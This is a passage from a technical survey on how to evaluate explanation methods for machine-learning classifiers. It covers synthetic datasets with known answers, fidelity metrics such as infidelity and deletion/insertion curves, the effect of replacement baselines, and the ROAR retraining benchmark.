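A rule's representativeness is its coverage. The anchor for the signed form, "A1 = 1 and A2 = 0 and A3 = 0", applies to 2 of the 16 possible forms, a coverage of 1/8. The anchor for the form with two faults, "A1 = 0", applies to half of them. Anchors therefore gives explanations of the same classifier that differ fourfold in representativeness, so a single figure for the method would have to be an average over instances.

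Such averages also depend on the classifier. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares Anchors with a new rule-finding method. Anchors' rules had relatively high coverage for decision trees and random forests, but for LightGBM, a more complex kind of tree ensemble, the new method had higher coverage on every dataset where it could run. However, the new method sets no minimum precision, and its precision for LightGBM was mostly 80–90%, while Anchors' rules were usually more precise. Dropping conditions from a rule raises its coverage and tends to lower its precision, so the two figures should be read together.

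The software doesn't always maximise coverage. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that calculating coverage for text can take a lot of computation, or be impossible if no collection of texts is available. The standard implementation therefore looks for the shortest rule instead, on the grounds that shorter rules tend to cover more.

Each attribution covers one instance, so attributions are usually averaged to give a broader picture, but this can hide features the classifier uses. The Shapley value of every feature averages to 0 over all 16 forms, because positive and negative contributions cancel. For example, a signature helps as much when it is present as it hurts when it is missing. Robnik-Šikonja's program avoids this by averaging positive and negative contributions separately. The averages are then +1/8 and −1/8 for the signature, +1/16 and −1/16 for each answer, and 0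 for the ink, which correctly identifies the three features the classifier uses.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing people a few selected examples instead of an average. Their procedure, SP-LIME, scores each feature by how much it matters across all the explanations, then picks a small set of instances whose explanations together include the highest-scoring features. They call the total score of the included features "coverage" too, although in Anchors that word refers to cases, not features. With local weighting, LIME's explanation of the signed form includes A1, A2 and A3. By SP-LIME's measure, that one form represents the classifier completely, but a person who saw only that explanation would not have seen a form fail.

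## Five artificial data sets with known explanations

When methods explain the same classifier differently, one way to judge them is to build a problem whose correct explanation is known in advance. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko did this in 2008, when they introduced EXPLAIN and had no objective measure of its output. They constructed five classification problems, wrote down the explanation each instance should get, and measured how far EXPLAIN's attributions were from it.

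### The 2008 experiment

Each problem suits one of five common learning algorithms, and each includes random features that have nothing to do with the class.

- **condInd:** several binary features give independent evidence about the class. This suits naive Bayes, which assumes such independence and multiplies the evidence together.
- **xor:** the class depends on whether an odd number of the important binary features equal 1. This suits a decision tree.
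- **groups:** the instances form clusters that determine the class. This suits the nearest-neighbour algorithm, which looks up the most similar training cases.
- **cross:** two numeric features divide a square into quarters, and diagonally opposite quarters share a class. This suits a support vector machine, which can fit a curved boundary.
- **chess:** the pattern is the same but with smaller squares, as on a chessboard. This suits a neural network.

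Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko trained all five algorithms on 1,000 instances of each problem and tested them on another 1,000. They set the true explanations by hand and calculated a normalised distance between these and EXPLAIN's attributions, where 0 is a perfect match.

On every problem, the best-suited algorithm had the smallest distance. This distance was 0.01 for the decision tree on xor and 0.04 for the support vector machine on cross. On condInd, the distances ranged from 0.06 to 0.27.

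The small distances are good evidence for EXPLAIN, because the result would probably have been far from the hand-set answer if the classifier had learned the wrong pattern or EXPLAIN had described the pattern incorrectly. But they don't favour EXPLAIN over other methods. In xor and cross, the important features play identical roles, so any definition that treats them alike gives them equal shares. For a classifier that has learned either problem perfectly, EXPLAIN and Shapley values agree exactly after normalisation.

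EXPLAIN substitutes the midpoints of intervals for numeric feature values, so the experiment also examined sensitivity to the number of intervals. For cross, suppose a feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the class changes at 0.5. The correct attribution for a perfect classifier is then 1/2. Two intervals have midpoints on either side of the boundary and give exactly 1/2. With three intervals, the middle midpoint falls on the boundary, and the attribution is 1/3 or 2/3. With 21 intervals, the error shrinks to about 0.02. Chess needs more intervals because its squares are narrower.

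Another test used duplicated features. A copy adds no information, but algorithms treat copies differently. Once a decision tree has split on one copy, it gains nothing from splitting on the other, so only the first should be assigned importance. Naive Bayes counts the evidence from both copies, so both should be assigned importance, and no single hand-set explanation is correct for the two classifiers.

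### Why a large distance is ambiguous

The five classifiers for condInd had accuracies between 0.86 and 0.90, but the largest distance was more than four times the smallest. Either the classifiers used the features differently, or EXPLAIN described some of the classifiers wrongly. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it compares each explanation with the problem rather than with the classifier.

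An invented problem similar to condInd shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are two equally common classes and four useful binary features, which equal the class in 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of instances. A natural hand-set answer credits each feature in proportion to its evidence, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is that feature's percentage. The table shows an instance in which all four features point to the correct class.

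| | Share of credit for the four features | Classifier's accuracy | Distance from hand-set answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set answer | 45%, 29%, 18%, 8% | | 0 |
| Classifier that copies the first feature | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 90.0% | 0.65 |
| Ideal naive Bayes, explained by EXPLAIN | 72%, 20%, 6%, 2% | 91.2% | 0.31 |

The two classifiers have similar accuracy and return the same class for 94% of instances. The simple classifier, naive Bayes, has learned the problem exactly, and EXPLAIN explains it correctly, but this explanation is the furthest from the hand-set answer, at a distance of 0.31. The distance arises because EXPLAIN measures changes in probability here, while the hand-set answer uses log-odds. Averaging log-odds instead reduces the distance to 0.

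*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls the difficulty of telling a classifier's error from an explanation's error the "blame problem". This problem also affects tests with no known answer. If hiding the pixels of a bird's body doesn't change the prediction "bird", an evaluator may conclude that the explanation was wrong to highlight the body, when the classifier may instead be responding badly to an image with a hole in it.

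### Accuracy and fidelity

The 2008 distance does not compare the explanation with true outcomes or with the classifier, so it is neither accuracy nor fidelity as the 2018 list defines them. A list of attributions has no accuracy of its own because it makes no predictions for new instances. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) gets around this by turning the attributions for many instances into a predictor.

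For each feature, they divide the training instances into 20 groups by the feature's value and average the attributions in each group. To make a prediction for a new instance, they add the averages for the groups it falls into to the classifier's average output. Suppose the bank's average predicted probability of repayment is 0.70. If an applicant's income usually adds 0.05, a permanent job adds 0.12 and debts subtract 0.10, the prediction is 0.77. Accuracy measures how well these predictions match actual repayments, and fidelity measures how well they match the classifier's outputs. Both are scored with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

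Only this predictor's overall level is fitted, so a clever learning algorithm cannot make up for a poor explanation. But because the predictor adds up separate effects, it loses everything that depends on combinations of features. For example, the average Shapley value for a "no" on either page is 0 across the bank's 16 possible forms, because a "no" helps as often as it hurts. The reconstructed predictor therefore uses only the signature and returns 1/2 for every signed form and 0 for every unsigned one. Its R² against the classifier is 1/3, even though every Shapley value is exact.

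Selbæk and Hammer proved that when features are independent, the best additive summary comes from partial dependence curves, which show the classifier's average output at each value of a feature. In their experiments on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, SHAP scored slightly below partial dependence when features were independent, as the proof implies, but came first on real data with dependent features. A ranking of explanation methods from artificial data with independent features may therefore not hold for a bank's data, where applicants' incomes, debts and job statuses are related.

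### Making the classifier match the data

A test could avoid the blame problem if it guaranteed that any accurate classifier would use the intended features. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) explain in *OpenXAI*, a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, why ordinary artificial data do not guarantee this. Suppose the class depends only on features A and B, but C closely follows A and D closely follows B. A classifier can then be very accurate using C and D instead, and an explanation that correctly names them will count as wrong.

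Their solution is a generator that produces well-separated clusters of instances with independent features inside each cluster. It randomly chooses which features matter in each cluster and gives them random weights. They proved that any accurate classifier trained on such data will follow the intended explanation.

Akhavan Rahnama disputes that this settles the question, giving an example with four clusters and a trained neural network. In one cluster, the intended explanation leaves out the horizontal feature, although the network's nearest decision boundary depends on it. The disagreement is partly about what it means for a feature to matter. Inside a cluster, small changes to the horizontal feature may not affect the class. But replacing its value with one drawn from the whole dataset can move the instance into another cluster, where a different rule applies. LIME with strong local weighting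 and SHAP with replacements from all the data could therefore give different answers and both be right.

### Classifiers whose weights are visible

Another way to avoid the blame problem is to explain a classifier that people can read directly. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, use its weights as the known answer. Their "ground truth fidelity" is the share of the explanation's k most important features that are also among the k features with the largest weights:

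fidelity = | top k of explanation ∩ top k of weights | / k

They set k to 5, so an explanation scores 0.6 if its top five features include three of the five features with the top weights. The score ignores the order of those features and the sizes of their attributions. Agarwal and colleagues also use logistic regression weights as a known answer in OpenXAI.

If explanations are compared with the classifier's own weights, a mismatch can no longer be due to the classifier ignoring the intended features. But the weights are the same for every instance, and Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, argue that an explanation of one prediction should also depend on that instance's values. They instead compare explanations with each feature's weight times its value. These products and the constant term add up to the prediction's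 log-odds.

The example is a classifier trained on the logical function AND, with log-odds of 0.69 + 0.422·x₁ + 0.422·x₂. The table gives three possible known answers for the input (1, 0), assuming all four inputs are equally common.

| Definition of the known answer | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| Weight × value | 0.422 | 0 |
| Weight × (value − average value) | 0.211 | −0.211 |

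The last row contains the Shapley values of the log-odds. Although it is clear exactly how this classifier works, the second feature can be as important as the first, irrelevant, or harmful to the prediction, depending on the measure. These results are all correct because they measure different things. The weight shows how sensitive the output is to the feature. Weight times value compares the feature with 0, and the Shapley value compares it with its average.

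With these weights, the classifier returns a probability above 0.5 for every input, so it misclassifies three of the four AND cases. This doesn't affect any row of the table.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces one value at a time with values from other instances. They used logistic regression and naive Bayes on 20 datasets. In some cases, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had little or even negative correlation with the known answer. The choice of baseline may account for part of this. The last two rows of the table become identical if every feature is first shifted to an average of 0, and preprocessing did have a large effect for logistic regression in the experiments. But the baseline is unlikely to be the whole reason, because a mismatch of baselines should cause trouble for linear regression too. Rahnama's *evaluating local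 explanations with mias*, which summarises the published version of the study, reports that LIME and KernelSHAP explained linear regression faithfully but failed on logistic regression and naive Bayes.

The best method also depended on the similarity measure. Local permutation importance was best by rank correlation, while LIME was best by Euclidean distance and by cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two lists. For example, if the known answer is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), then (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) has the right order but badly wrong sizes, so it scores better by rank correlation. By Euclidean distance, (0.45, 0.25, 0.30) scores better because its sizes are nearly right, although it swaps the last two features. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues recommend rank correlation because users often see only a short ranked list. That suits those users, but not someone who wants to know whether income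 mattered twice as much as debts.

### Testing the metrics on decision trees

Researchers can also use known explanations to test the metrics they rely on when the correct explanation is unknown. Most fidelity metrics change the features that an explanation ranks highly and check whether the classifier's output changes. A good metric should give a high score to an explanation known to be correct.

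In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024; journal version 2025), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover tested four fidelity metrics on decision trees. The trees took images of circles, squares and crosses and returned a number that depended on how many of each shape were present. There were two data sets, one with black backgrounds and one with textured backgrounds, and each had 52,000 images, 2,000 of them for testing. The known explanation for each image was the set of pixels the tree checked, weighted by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training cases are at each branching point.

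| Metric | Score the study expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use. Their stronger evidence is that three of the four metrics became much worse between the two collections, even though they derived the explanations by the same rule and the trees had similar prediction errors. A likely cause is that the metrics' changes to the images create off-distribution inputs. For example, a black patch looks normal on a black background but strange on a textured one.

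The scores on black backgrounds are weaker evidence, because the "perfect" explanation depends on how the steps in the tree are weighted, even though the path through it is certain. A tree for the bank's forms might check the signature, then the first answer, then the second. Knowing the first answer doesn't make the outcome any less mixed, so weighting features by the fall in impurity gives the first answer 0 and the second all the weight for the match. Weighting them by the impurity at each branching point gives the two answers equal weight. The results of a metric that measures changes in output may differ from these weights without being wrong.

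For Region Perturbation, even the expected score of 1 is doubtful. This metric measures the average fall in the output as parts of the image are changed, so its best possible score depends on how far a particular output can fall.

The construction of the images has a similar weakness. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), which introduced the method used to generate them, checked its known explanations by comparing them with LIME's. LIME had shown high fidelity in an earlier experiment in the same study, but the check is partly circular if the images are then used to judge methods like LIME.

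Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts and checked which metrics detected the damage. This let them test metrics without defining a perfect explanation. Infidelity failed to detect that an explanation's values had been shuffled. Complexity and sparseness, which reward explanations that concentrate on few features, gave the damaged version a better score than the intact one. The test doesn't show how close any score is to the truth, but a metric that scores a deliberately damaged explanation better than the intact one isn't measuring fidelity.

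### Constructed tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently begun to construct the classifier as well as the data in some tests. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small neural networks by hand, each with one specific behaviour. In one network, a second feature can cancel the effect of the first, as when a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

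All the methods did well on a simple weighted sum, but not on the cancelling features, where the average squared error on the hand-written network was 0.055 for a sampling estimate of Shapley values and 0.470 for KernelSHAP. Since both methods estimate Shapley values, the gap probably comes from the settings or from estimation error, and it is little evidence for or against Shapley values as a definition. The benchmark's known answers come from replacing inputs with a baseline, usually 0, so they depend on that choice.

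The clearest success of *XAI-Units* was finding a bug in Captum, a widely used software library. One hand-written network had features that could not affect the predicted class, but DeepLIFT, a method that traces contributions back through a network, gave them large attributions. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied one of DeepLIFT's steps in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error from 62.9 to 0. They knew the explanation was wrong because they had written the network themselves.

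They lost this certainty when they trained networks on images of shapes against varied backgrounds. For a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, about 95% of the attribution fell on the shape. For a vision transformer, which can combine distant parts of an image from the start, about 70% did. The transformer may really have used the background, or the methods may have explained it badly. The condInd results are ambiguous in the same way.

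*AGOP-IxG* (2026) scores only correctly classified instances to limit the problem. One of its datasets has 20 features, of which 5 determine the class. The known explanation scores each feature by the size of its weight times the feature's distance from its average. About 921 of 1,000 test instances per run were classified correctly. Scoring only these excludes the classifier's plain errors, but a network can still reach the right class by using the features differently from the formula that generated the data.

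Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead take the known answer from the trained classifier's own behaviour:

importance of a part = output for the instance − output with that part changed

For bird silhouettes, the change removes a part such as a wing or the tail. The design that these images build on also includes birds with missing parts in the training data, so that the altered images are not off-distribution. For tabular data, each feature has 101 evenly spaced values, and the change lowers it by one step.

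On silhouettes, LIME was the worst of six methods when measured by the overlap between its attributions and the known answer, but the best by the other two measures. On tables, a method that calculates the gradient (the output's rate of change) scored 0.98 out of 1 for overlap, while KernelSHAP scored 0.60 and LIME 0.56. But the known answer for tables was the output change over a step of 1/100, which is almost the same as a gradient, so the gradient method was bound to do well. KernelSHAP compared each feature with 0, so it measured something different. The result is therefore no reason to prefer gradients for tabular data.

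The known answer is also calculated by changing only one part at a time, so, like EXPLAIN, it would give every feature of the bank's form with two faults an importance of 0. Correct Shapley values for that form would therefore count as errors.

### Using these tests with real data

Constructed tests are most useful to a bank for ruling out explanation programs. If a program gives large attributions to features that cannot affect a hand-written classifier, the bank should not trust it with real applicants. A test can also expose a specific weakness, such as poor handling of features that cancel each other. That weakness matters to the bank only if its own classifier contains such features, and finding that out is one of the reasons the bank wanted an explanation.

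Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on hand-written networks may not carry over to real ones. Akhavan Rahnama makes the same point about readable models, because developers designed these explanation methods for classifiers that nobody can read. Failure on logistic regression is a bad sign for a method, but success doesn't guarantee that it will work on a large neural network.

The bank can make a test more relevant by applying a simple lending rule to its real applicants instead of training a classifier. The features then have realistic values and correlations, and the bank knows exactly how each decision is made. The correct attribution still depends on whether the bank compares an applicant with zero, with the average applicant or with someone almost identical, and this choice can change which explanation method scores best.

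## Measuring fidelity by deleting parts of an image

Researchers have no known correct explanation of how a large neural network classifies a photograph, so they test an explanation's fidelity by removing the parts of the image it ranks as most important. If a heat map marks a bird's head as the main reason for the prediction "bird", covering the head should lower the probability of "bird" more than covering the sky does. The test needs only the classifier, the input, the explanation and something to replace the removed pixels, but the choice of replacement can change which explanation scores best.

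### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, described the two most popular tests of this kind, deletion and insertion. Deletion has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution and record the classifier's probability for the class it predicted.
2. Set the most important pixels to zero, which makes them black, and run the classifier again.
3. Continue with the next most important pixels until the whole image is black.
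4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A good explanation makes the probability fall early, so a small area is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so the probability should rise early and a large area is better.

Suppose a picture of a bird has four equal parts: head, body, branch and sky. An explanation ranks them in that order, and as they turn black one by one, the probability of "bird" falls from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The area under the curve is about 0.29. With the reverse ranking, the probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.05, for an area of about 0.65.

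The two tests use different replacements for practical reasons. If the restored pixels happen to form an oval on a plain background, a classifier may label the image a balloon. Blurring the background makes this mistake less likely because it avoids sharp edges. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to evaluate RISE, their own explanation method. RISE makes thousands of copies of an image, each with random parts blacked out. As Covert and colleagues describe it, a pixel's attribution is roughly the average output over the copies that keep the pixel. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE scored better on both tests, for both of the networks explained, than LIME, Grad-CAM (which uses a network's internal activity) and a sliding window that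 covers one square at a time.

However, RISE and the deletion test both replace pixels with black. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) warned in *How Good is your Explanation?* that a fidelity test might favour methods that use the same replacement internally. RISE's lead on the insertion test is better evidence, because that test used blur instead of black.

The tests don't always agree on an order. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) ran both on 100 ImageNet images, with these results for five of its methods:

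| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| ε-LRP | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

RISE and LIME score best on insertion and worst on deletion. Scores varied a lot from image to image, so the small gaps mean little, but *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives a plausible reason for the reversal. Sharp heat maps do better on deletion because the classifier's score drops fastest when the first few pixels removed are the decisive ones. More spread-out maps do better on insertion because a classifier needs supporting detail to recognise an almost empty image.

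*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, October 2026) reports the same conflict for two networks that classify brain tumours in MRI scans. One had ordinary training, and the other was also trained to produce heat maps that move with the image when it is flipped or cropped. Insertion favoured the second network, by 0.78 to 0.73, while deletion, where lower is better, favoured the ordinary one, by 0.36 to 0.41. These gaps are no larger than the variation between test groups, so chance could explain them. The scores also come from two different classifiers, and each score depends on how its classifier reacts to damaged images as well as on the quality of its heat maps.

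### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Other measures also use the sizes of the attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as the expected squared gap between the change that the attributions predict and the change observed:

infidelity = E[ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

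Here I is a random perturbation of the instance x, φ is the list of attributions, and I·φ is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its attribution. For attributions that already refer to the complete replacement of a feature, such as EXPLAIN's, the predicted change is the sum of the attributions of the replaced features. Lower infidelity is better.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, used a correlation instead:

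faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ φ_i over i in S , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

S runs over random groups of features, all of the same size. A value of 1 means that the predicted and observed changes are perfectly correlated.

Suppose a loan applicant has three features: income, job and debts. The predicted probability of repayment falls by 0.30 when the program replaces income and job, by 0.27 when it replaces income and debts, and by 0.15 when it replaces job and debts. The table shows how three explanations score against these changes.

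| Attributions (income, job, debts) | Predicted changes for the three pairs | Infidelity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.32, 0.25, 0.17 | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| 0.40, 0.24, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.50, 0.34 | 0.068 | 0.96 |
| 0.12, 0.10, 0.14 | 0.22, 0.26, 0.24 | 0.005 | −0.19 |

Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged but makes infidelity about 170 times worse. The last explanation wrongly ranks debts first, yet it has much lower infidelity than the doubled one because its attributions are about the right size. The doubled explanation is still the better choice for someone who reads only the order of the reasons, but the last is better for someone who reads the amounts.

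Infidelity is really a family of measures, because the user chooses the perturbation. Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods are each the best possible for some choice:

| Perturbation | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | The gradient |
| One feature at a time set to zero | The change in output when that feature is zero |
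| Random groups set to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley values |
| All features moved to one baseline together | Any list that adds up to the total change |

The choice of perturbation may determine which explanation method gets the best infidelity score, so a benchmark that reports infidelity without specifying the perturbation is incomplete. For images, Yeh and colleagues recommend removing squares rather than scattered single pixels, because removing a pixel takes away little information while its neighbours remain.

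In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) put eight fidelity measures into a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response to each, and how to combine the results. They also prove that infidelity and two measures from research on text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the features the explanation names are removed. Sufficiency is the fall when only those features remain, so a low value is better.

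The same explanation can have perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness. Suppose the bank's form with two faults, a missing signature and mismatched answers, is rejected and the explanation is "no signature". If we know only that the signature is missing, the form is certain to fail, so sufficiency is perfect. If we instead hide whether the form is signed, it still fails because the answers don't match, so comprehensiveness is zero, the worst result here.

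Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is mistaken. An explanation such as "no signature" could mean that the missing signature was enough for rejection or that fixing it would help, and these are different claims. They would choose the measure based on how people will use the explanation. That works for a customer who wants to know what to correct, or for an auditor who wants to know whether the stated reason justified the decision, but it doesn't help much with general benchmarks, which rank methods for no particular use.

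### The replacement value on the bank's form

The choice of replacement value can reverse the result even when the measure is fixed. For example, if we ignore ink colour, the bank's signed form with "no" on both pages is the instance (1,0,0). The classifier returns 1 because A1 = 1 and A2 = A3.

If the test replaces features with 0, only A1 matters, as it did for SHAP with a baseline of zeros. If the test replaces features with 1, A1 does not matter, because it is already 1. A2 and A3 both matter, because changing either one alone creates a mismatch between them.

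An explanation can use either replacement value, or average the outputs over both, as EXPLAIN does. The table gives the infidelity of all three explanations when the test replaces one feature at a time.

| Explanation (A1, A2, A3) | Test uses 0 | Test uses 1 | Test averages over 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (computed with 0) | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 1 (computed with 1) | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 (EXPLAIN) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

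Each explanation gets a perfect score only on the test that uses the same replacement value, so the test mostly checks whether the two values match.

The result also depends on how many features the test removes at once. If the test replaces pairs of features with 1, both answers change, so they still match and the output stays at 1. The explanation computed with 0 then has a faithfulness correlation of 1, while the explanation computed with 1, the same value the test uses, has a correlation of −1.

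The area under the deletion curve also depends on the replacement value. With 0 as the replacement, removing the signature first gives an area of 1/6, and removing it last gives 5/6. With 1 as the replacement, both orders give 2/3. The "empty" form is then (1,1,1), which is itself a valid form, signed and with "yes" on both pages, so the curve ends at a pass even though all the content should have been removed.

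Bhatt and colleagues list three common ways to choose a baseline: find an input on which the output is close to zero, use the average of the training data, or have a generative model fill in the gap. The first would rule out the all-ones form but would not determine which baseline to use, because the all-zero form also qualifies, and using it gives the answers no credit.

### How replacements change the order on ImageNet

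Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, a manuscript they posted in December 2025, tested how much this matters for real networks. They explained the predictions of a ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, with more than 15 attribution methods. For deletion they used over 2,000 ImageNet images and varied only what replaced the removed pixels. They had 11 replacements of four kinds:

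- **single colours**, such as black or the average colour of the dataset
- **random noise**
- **material from the same image**, such as its average colour or its own pixels in shuffled order
- **scrambled frequencies**, which keep some of the image's overall pattern

The deletion rankings of the methods changed so much with what replaced the deleted parts of the image that Picard and colleagues think a researcher could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. The deletion rankings were equally unreliable with a vision transformer.

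Picard and colleagues show that, even for a linear classifier, the correct ranking of pixels depends on how the pixels are changed. Suppose two pixels have weights 3 and 1 and values 0.2 and 0.9. Turning each one black lowers the output by 0.6 and 0.9 respectively, so the second pixel should rank first. Darkening each by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.3 and 0.1, so the first pixel should rank first. They prove that, for linear classifiers, black replacements favour methods that rank pixels by weight times value, including RISE, Integrated Gradients and covering one pixel at a time.

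They also state that adding random noise between 0 and 1 favours methods that rank pixels by weight alone, such as the plain gradient. The proof contains a small error. This noise brightens pixels on average, which raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the lowest deletion score goes to the reverse order, smallest weight first. Their order is right for noise that darkens pixels on average. In both cases the best order does not depend on the pixels' values, so the conclusion that it depends on the replacement still holds.

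Insertion gave a much steadier ranking for the ResNet50 across 14,000 explanations, though its ranking for the vision transformer was slightly unstable. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. They interpret this to mean that insertion mostly measures how quickly a method brings the images closer to the training data. A steady insertion ranking can therefore reveal little about how the network treats ordinary photographs.

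Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of 12 methods still changed across 10 replacements when they scored each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Other researchers had proposed this combined score as a more stable measure, but Picard and colleagues suggest that the earlier tests lacked replacements that remove a lot of information.

A good replacement should remove information without making the image strange, and none of the 11 did both well. Several still gave the network information. When one of these replacements filled the whole image, the ResNet50 often confidently assigned it to a class, much as the bank's classifier passes the all-ones form. Picard and colleagues instead used optimisation to find an image that produces almost no activity in the network's last internal layer, which balanced the two aims better. But the image differs for each network, and the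 optimisation may not find the best one, so rankings made with it are hard to compare across classifiers.

### Explanations trained to score well

If fidelity means the area under these curves, a method could optimize it directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, October 2026) presents such a method, Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to rank an image's pixels using the classifier's internal representation of the image. Each training step keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest and adjusts the ranking so that the classifier stays confident in its original prediction.

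Training used 10,000 ImageNet images, with the replaced pixels filled with black, blur or noise, chosen at random. The test used 1,000 other images, with black for deletion and blur for insertion. The final score was the insertion area minus the deletion area, which Picard and colleagues had found unstable.

Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.49, compared with 0.42 for RISE, 0.37 for Integrated Gradients and 0.29 for the plain gradient. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on an older network, VGG16, where it scored 0.14 below RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking from what it learned in training, without trying changes to the new image. That also makes it fast. It takes about 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE takes nearly 13 seconds.

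A high deletion or insertion score is at least partly independent evidence for a method based on some other principle, but if the method was trained to optimise that score, a high result mainly shows that the training worked. An optimised ranking could even score well because the network reacts oddly to black patches, and a test that uses black patches would not reveal this.

Møller and colleagues know that the scores depend on the replacement. They point out that they used two replacements in evaluation and three in training, and that Ra-NEM outperformed RISE and Integrated Gradients on one classifier with noise, black and blur. But Ra-NEM was trained with all three, so a replacement not used in training would be a harder test. Another measure, the share of the image that must turn black before the predicted class changes, is also a deletion test with black pixels. On a ResNet50, that share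 was 17% for Ra-NEM and 24% for RISE.

Their remaining checks are more independent. Ra-NEM's attributions changed little when the researchers added slight noise to an image, and changed almost completely when they randomised the classifier's weights. So the rankings are stable and depend on the classifier. Neither check shows that the top-ranked pixels are the ones the classifier uses on an intact photograph.

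### Off-distribution images and retraining

A black patch removes information, but it also makes the image unlike those the network was trained on. If the output falls, either could be the cause. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated the two effects in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with an experiment on ImageNet. A ResNet50 classified 76.7% of intact test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%.

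The original network lost 76 points of accuracy on the damaged images, but the new network lost only 13, so most of the information had survived the damage. The original network lost the other 63 points because the damaged images looked unlike its training images, and a deletion test would have counted that loss as evidence about the pixels.

Their remedy is RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR, which appeared at a conference in 2019:

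1. Explain the classifier's prediction for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with those ranked highest.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for other shares.

A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better explanation. Because the new network has learned that the replacement colour carries no information, the replacement alone should no longer lower accuracy.

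Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

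On three image datasets, three gradient methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than a random ranking. Averaging the squares of many noisy gradients, or taking their variance, did far better. Averaging the noisy gradients without squaring them did worse than using a single gradient, although it took more computation.

#### What retraining costs

The experiment covered 18 ways of ranking pixels, five shares of removed pixels and three image collections, with five training runs for each combination. This required training about 1,350 networks, which few groups have the computing resources to do. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of pixel removal, with three runs each. These 120 training runs were too many to do on ImageNet, so it used CIFAR-10, a collection of very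 small images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also used CIFAR-10. Results for small images and networks may not hold for the large ones that people most want to explain.

#### Replies to ROAR

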